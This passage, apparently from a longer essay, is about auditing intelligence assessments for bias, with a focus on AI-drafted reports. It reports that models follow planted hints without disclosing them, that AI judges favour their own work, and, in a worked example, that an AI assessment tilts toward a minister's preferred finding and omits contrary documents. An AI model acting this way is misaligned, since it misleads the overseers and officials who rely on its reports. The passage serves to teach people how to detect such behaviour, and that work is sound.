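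With a single rater, then, most of the difference between a report that passes and one that fails may come from who read it. This matters when reviewers search a large collection for faults. A board that reads 400 sound reports and wrongly faults one in 20 will condemn 20, about as many as the CIA retracted. A second review catches such mistakes only if the second reviewers don't know which reports the first ones condemned, and Ellis's team presumably did.

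Averaging also reduces only the errors that raters don't share. Suppose each rater's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and every rater scores unwelcome reports one point too low. With nine raters, the standard deviation of their average is only 0.5 points, but the average for unwelcome reports is still one point too low. Adding more reviewers chosen by the same official could make a biased review look more reliable without making it fairer.

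### Checking the reviewer

As in the parallel-case test, reviewers should write their criteria before opening the reports. "How many independent sources support this judgment?" is a better criterion than "Does the committee accept the conclusion?", which tempts reviewers to grade their own opinions. They should also decide in advance how many sources "high confidence" needs and the cut-off date for evidence.

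Somebody other than the reviewers should then draw a random sample that includes reports whose conclusions the reviewers like. Without those, nobody could tell whether the reviewers fault unwelcome reports more often. Suppose the reviewers read 30 welcome and 30 unwelcome reports, and fault one welcome report and six unwelcome ones. If they were equally likely to fault either kind, a result at least this lopsided against the unwelcome reports would occur about 5% of the time. The analysts may have done worse work on the unwelcome reports, or the reviewers may have read them more harshly.

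Hiding who wrote a report and what it concluded helps to separate these explanations. An assistant can remove the names, dates and office, and give reviewers only the evidence and the question. Each reviewer writes down the conclusion and confidence level the evidence supports before seeing what the analysts wrote. The assistant can also reverse a report's conclusion for half the reviewers, adjust the evidence to match, and check whether reviewers are more forgiving when they like the answer.

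This works for ordinary reports but not for famous ones. Any reviewer who read that a foreign leader "aspired" to help a candidate would recognise the 2017 assessment. For such reports, the best protection available is to use reviewers from opposing sides. They should score the report separately before they meet, because a joint text may leave out whatever either side refuses to sign. They can then list their remaining disagreements and what evidence would settle each one.

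A stake can also affect when a review happens. The CIA's analysis directorate routinely reviews its work on controversial subjects, but officers told the agency's reviewers that it hadn't done so for the Russia assessment because the subject was too politically sensitive. Eight years later, a director who had long attacked the Russia investigation ordered the first internal review. If the agency reviewed a random sample of its assessments every year, no director would choose which ones to examine or when.

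## Checking a single AI-written assessment

Reviewers of the 2016 assessment on Russia could interview its drafters and read their emails, but reviewers of an AI-drafted report have nobody to interview.

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA deputy director who led the review of the 19 retracted or revised reports, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* describes the tools he expects to follow, which will help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. Ellis said the tools wouldn't do the analysts' thinking. But a key judgment states an assessment's conclusion, and an analyst who edits a model's draft of one starts from the model's framing.

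It isn't clear how much people contributed to that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, but Government Executive's account of Ellis's speech doesn't make that claim. This matters because a reviewer can question an analyst who chose the sources or corrected the draft. By September, Ellis was saying that the agency was already giving officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*.

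A reader who has only the finished assessment can check very little of it. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* points out that a generated assessment can have the structure and confidence language of a real one without showing which source supports which sentence. The analytic standards require that link, and a reviewer could always ask a human author to supply it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* is more hopeful. Human reports already leave out rejected hypotheses and their authors' doubts about sources, and AI tools could record every such step as they work. That record would help a great deal if the recorded steps were the ones that produced the conclusion.

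### Reading the stated reasoning

Many AI models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer. A model produces this reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what determined the answer, even though it looks like the record The Cipher Brief calls for.

To test whether an AI model discloses what influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. When the model follows the hint, they check whether it mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

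Newer models may acknowledge hints more often in their reasoning and still leave them out of their answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Two other models acknowledged them in about 98% of their chains of thought and 3 to 5% of their answers. Someone who received only the answers would have learned almost nothing about the hints.

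Likelihood ratios show how much a reader should be reassured when a report doesn't mention an influence on its conclusion. Suppose there is an even chance that a minister's known preference drove the conclusion, and that the model that wrote the report mentions the preference only if it drove the conclusion. The reader finds no mention of it.

| What the reader has | How often the text mentions a preference that drove the conclusion | Chance that the preference drove it, given no mention |
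|---|---|---|
| The final report only | 0% | 50% |
| Reasoning from a model that seldom acknowledges influences | 25% | 43% |
| Reasoning from a model that usually does | 93% | 7% |

A reader can rarely be sure that the last row applies, though it would be reassuring if it did. Researchers measured the 93% with hints they had planted, and the rate for a minister's preference could be quite different. The measurements are also uncertain. In *Lie to Me*, two automated methods of judging whether reasoning acknowledged a hint gave overall rates of 70% and 83%. They differed by 43 percentage points on hints that invite the model to agree with somebody, the kind most like a client's wishes.

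A mention of the minister's view in a model's reasoning doesn't by itself show motivated reasoning, because models often restate the request before they begin. "The minister believes the policy works" may only summarize the instructions. It becomes evidence when the model then acts on it, for example by setting aside an unfavorable study because the minister wouldn't like it.

A complete and accurate record of an AI's reasoning can also contain motivated reasoning, just as Kunda's sincere reasoners could have written down every step of a one-sided case. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that persuasive reasoning can mislead a weaker AI model assigned to check it. Stated reasoning is therefore worth requesting mainly because it sometimes shows that the assessment was motivated.

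### Looking inside the model

A language model turns each piece of text it reads or writes into long lists of numbers, called activations, which its successive layers update. A hint can affect the answer only through these activations, whether or not the model mentions the hint.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal when a hint has driven its answer. They gave three models thousands of multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards each possible answer. Comparing the responses sorts almost all of them into three categories.

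| Category | Answer without the hint | Hinted answer | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B | B |
| Resistant | A | B | A |
| Aligned | B | B | B |

A reader who sees only the hinted version can recognise the resistant case, because its answer differs from the hint. The reader can't tell the motivated case from the aligned one, because both end in B.

One kind of hint attributed the answer to an expert, another presented it as the model's own earlier reply in the conversation, and a third hid it in a data tag beside the question. The supposed earlier reply was the most effective and the tag the least. Models resisted the hints most often on algebra problems and less often on common-sense questions. Little's model of wishes similarly predicts the most distortion where the evidence is least conclusive.

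Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, which are small statistical models that predict a category from the activations. They tested the probes on questions not used in training, and for the expert and tag hints they removed responses whose reasoning openly mentioned the hint. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the whole exchange, told it what the hint was, and asked it to judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

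After the model had finished reasoning, the probes separated motivated from aligned answers better than GPT-5-nano did, by a wide margin for two of the models and a smaller one for the third. Before the model started reasoning, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. In one example, a model answered A to a science question but switched to B when a tag pointed to B. It defended B in its reasoning without mentioning the tag. The probe detected the switch, which GPT-5-nano missed.

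In one model, a probe of the activations identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could recover the hint even when the model didn't follow it, so finding a hint in the activations doesn't show that it had any effect.

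### What a probe would tell the reader of one report

The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen motivated case gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing would give 50%. Probes used before any reasoning to separate motivated cases from all the others had AUCs between 65% and 82%.

A probe with an AUC of 82% does much better than guessing across thousands of questions, but its result is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose a client's preference has driven 20 reports in 100. If the probe's scores for the two groups of reports follow bell curves of equal width, and the evaluator sets the threshold midway between them, the probe flags about 74% of the preference-driven reports and 26% of the rest. It flags 15 preference-driven reports and 21 others, so a flagged report has a 42% chance of being preference-driven.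 With an AUC of 65%, the chance is 28%, compared with 20% for a report picked at random.

The comparison with GPT-5-nano also somewhat favours the probes. The probes were trained on many labelled examples of the same model answering the same kind of question, while GPT-5-nano had only a written description of its task. A stronger language model might have done better than GPT-5-nano.

It's also debatable whether these models were showing motivated reasoning. Someone who changes an answer because an expert disagrees may be behaving sensibly, and a tag marked "correct choice" is information too. The same difficulty arose with the lawyer's remarks in the forensic experiment. But a reader can fairly object to a chain of thought that presents a borrowed answer as if the model had worked it out.

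The CIA's readers would face larger obstacles. The three models were small, with four to eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each. The questions had a fixed list of answers, which an intelligence assessment lacks. The researchers also knew exactly which hint to look for, whereas the pressure on an assessment may come from the wording of a request, the choice of documents or the model's training. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that researchers still need to test the method on more general tasks and subtler biases, and to find out which features of the activations the probes use.

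Running a probe also requires access to the model's weights, the parameters the model uses to compute its activations. Companies that sell the most capable models usually keep the weights private. A company could run a probe for a customer, but it would be reporting on its own product.

A simpler way to check a single important report is to ask the model the same question with and without the hint, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did to get their labels. Anyone who can use the model can do this. A probe is most useful when someone has to screen far more reports than they could run twice.

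### Asking another model

An evaluator can also give the report to an AI judge, a model that scores or ranks AI-written work. A judge may rate its own work more highly than it deserves, a bias called self-preference.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen favored their own answers. Each model answered 620 real questions from American doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and its own model ranked it third, the bias was two places.

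All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and it fell by only about 0.09 places when they told the judges which model had written each answer. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was roughly half as large.

Every judge ranked the same text, so a strong model can't produce this result just by writing good answers. But the measure uses the other judges' average as the standard. A model that gives the most weight to completeness will write complete answers and rank them highly. As with advisers A and B, this may reflect its criteria for a good answer rather than a bias towards itself.

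### How much of it is favouritism?

Much of the earlier evidence for self-preference is weaker than it looked. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer, so if it picks its own wrong answer, it may only be guessing.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour wrong answers because they wrote them, by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers about 35% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers less often than other models'. Only about half of the findings from four earlier sets of experiments remained statistically significant when the experiments were repeated.

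Guessing is a poor explanation for the medical results, though. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. That would overrate the weakest models and underrate the strongest, but Ansari and colleagues found that every judge favoured its own answers.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that some judges marked their own down. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, which removes clues from style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. When labels were added, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

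Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found that models share a preference for AI-written text. He reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films, with each model judging text by all five. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

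Żatuchin tested for self-preference by separating three influences on each choice: how attractive the writer's text was to every judge, how much the judge liked AI text in general, and whether writer and judge were the same model. On products, AI text won 78.8% of the time when the model that wrote it was the judge and 77.5% when another model was. With all three subjects pooled, the advantage of being judged by the same model was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but it could have missed one of two or three. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the answer affects his business.

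These results can be reconciled because the tasks differed. The product descriptions all drew on the same facts, so a judge had little to agree or disagree with. Answering a doctor's question requires an opinion about treatment, and a model that gets the treatment wrong when answering will probably make the same mistake when judging. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an experiment by Tan and colleagues, which found a large own-model advantage of about 15 points. The models in that experiment had written passages that answered factual questions, so a model's own passage was also the one that matched the answer it would have given anyway.

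If that is right, much of what researchers call self-preference is agreement. Agreement may not explain all of it, because in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) the bias was stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own. An evaluator has the same reason for caution either way. Suppose a model misreads one source in ten. If an independent judge catches 80% of the misreadings, 2% of the sources remain misread. If a second copy of the same model catches only 30%, because it makes many of the same mistakes, 7% remain misread.

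### Choosing a judge

Having a different model from the same company check the assessment is only a partial solution. *Who Judges Matters* (Żatuchin, 2026) never let a judge score its own work, and still found that judges favoured models from their own family by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. A judge from another developer avoids this favouritism, and is also less likely to share any bias that the first model might have towards its own developer.

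Using a panel of AI judges from five companies doesn't avoid the bias toward AI-written text that all the models seem to share. Given an analyst's draft and a machine's, the judges could all choose the machine's for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

A biased judge can still be right about which work is better. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback on programming exercises from OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants. Human experts rated the model's feedback higher on average than the assistants', and the model rated its own feedback higher than the experts did. Someone who relied on the model's scores would have been right that its feedback was better but would have overestimated the difference.

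Companies face this problem when they use their own models to measure themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. If the models overrated their own work, the 26% could have been too high. A constant bias couldn't account for most of the rise, but a change in the rating model or in how it interprets "leads" might. Anthropic also has a stake in the result, but it's hard to say in which direction, since a high figure advertises the product and may also alarm regulators. To check the figure, researchers outside the company could have people and another developer's model re-rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

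### Does the summary overstate the source?

Judges are probably most useful when they have a narrow question to answer. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found with nine small models that "Which summary is better?" is too broad. The models read an article and two summaries of about 100 words, one by a person and one by an AI system, and picked the better summary. They saw each pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever text comes first or last.

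The judges rarely chose the human summary. Most preferred the AI version more strongly the further its wording was from the human one, and the preference extended to summaries by a model with only a billion parameters. Nobody checked the AI summaries for accuracy, so they may sometimes have been better. But approval from a judge with such a strong preference can't reassure a reader that an AI summary hasn't overstated its source.

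An evaluator can test for that with the claim-by-claim comparison that exposed the White Paper on Iraq. With an AI summariser, she can also write the source herself. For example, she could write a document with 20 hedged claims in favour of a policy and 20 against it, all equally important and equally uncertain. She would then ask for a summary and count the claims that it states with more certainty than the source does.

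If a summary drops the hedges from 18 claims, nine favouring the policy and nine opposing it, the summariser is careless about uncertainty but has no visible lean. If 14 favour the policy and four oppose it, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided in the policy's favour only about 1.5% of the time. A reader should also count the claims the summary omits, because a summariser that drops every unwelcome claim can't overstate any of them.

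A lean of this kind might come from the model's training or from something in the request. To find out, she can tell the summariser that its reader supports the policy, then start again and say the reader opposes it. If the lean reverses, the model is responding to what she said about the reader. If the lean stays the same, it has another cause, perhaps the wording of the document she wrote.

### A worked check

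Suppose an official wants to know whether foreign fishing boats cut an undersea cable on purpose. She gives an AI system 12 documents and mentions that the minister would prefer to hear that it was deliberate, because he has already promised sanctions. The system returns a one-page assessment that the boats "very likely" cut the cable deliberately, with a probability of 86%.

She first traces each claim to its source. The system can suggest which document supports the claim, but she opens the documents herself because the references may be wrong.

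| Claim in the assessment | What she finds |
|---|---|
| Two boats crossed the cable within an hour of the break | The ship-tracking log gives times that match |
| The boats switched off their trackers | The coastguard reports that one boat lost its signal, "possibly because of weather" |
| The damage indicates a dragged anchor | The engineer agrees, but adds that the marks fit an accident equally well |
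| The boats' owner has links to a foreign navy | A newspaper attributes this to one unnamed official |
| Similar boats have cut cables deliberately before | Nothing in the 12 documents |

The second claim overstates its source, and the third omits the more important half of the engineer's finding. The fourth obscures how weak the evidence is. The fifth may come from the model's training data, or it may be false, so she deletes it unless she can find a source.

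Next she looks for omitted evidence, which she can do because she supplied the full record. Besides the four documents she has just opened, three others are relevant: a radio call in which a crew reported a snagged anchor, a storm warning, and an insurer's list of nine accidental breaks in the same strait. All three suggest an accident, and the assessment mentions none of them. If the system had left out three of the seven relevant documents at random, the chance of omitting exactly those three would have been 1 in 35.

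In a new session that doesn't mention the minister, she asks the system to list every relevant document and say which conclusion each one supports and how strongly. It lists all seven, including the three missing from the assessment. The system could evidently use those three, so their omission needs another explanation. If it had searched for the documents itself, she would also need its search log.

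Then she reverses the preference, using three versions of the request that differ only in what the minister would like to hear. She writes that he would "prefer" an answer, not that he believes it, because his belief might reflect secret information that a sensible analyst would take into account. A model can give different answers to the same request, so she runs each version 20 times, always in a new session.

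| What the request says the minister prefers | Average probability that it was deliberate | Odds | Runs that reached 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate act | 86% | 6 to 1 | 16 of 20 |
| Nothing | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 4 of 20 |
| An accident | 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 of 20 |

If the minister's preference made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 16 and 4 in that direction would arise less than once in 5,000 attempts. Compared with the neutral version, his wish for a finding that the act was deliberate multiplied the odds of that finding by four, while the opposite wish divided them by only 1.5. Adding the neutral version takes her 20 more runs, but it lets her separate these two effects. The experiment on forensic experts couldn't do so because it had no neutral group.

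She now knows that the preference influenced the assessment, and that 60% better reflects how the system evaluates the documents. But 60% may still be wrong. If training has biased the model against the country the boats came from, that bias is present in all three versions. She can check for it by changing the country's name throughout the documents and running the neutral version again.

Finally, she gives the neutral draft and the 12 documents to a model from another developer, after removing anything that identifies the first model or mentions the minister. For each claim, she asks which document supports it, whether the claim is stronger than the document, and which passage shows this, instead of asking whether the assessment is good.

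She has also planted three overstatements in the draft to test the judge. If it missed all three, a lack of objections to the rest of the draft would be little reason to trust it. The judge finds all three. It also flags the claim about the crossing times, which she had checked and accepted. According to the judge, the tracking log uses Greenwich time, while the cable company recorded the break in local time, two hours ahead.

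She opens both documents and confirms that the boats crossed the cable about two hours after it broke. The first model had missed this in all 60 runs because it misread the log in the same way whatever the minister wanted.
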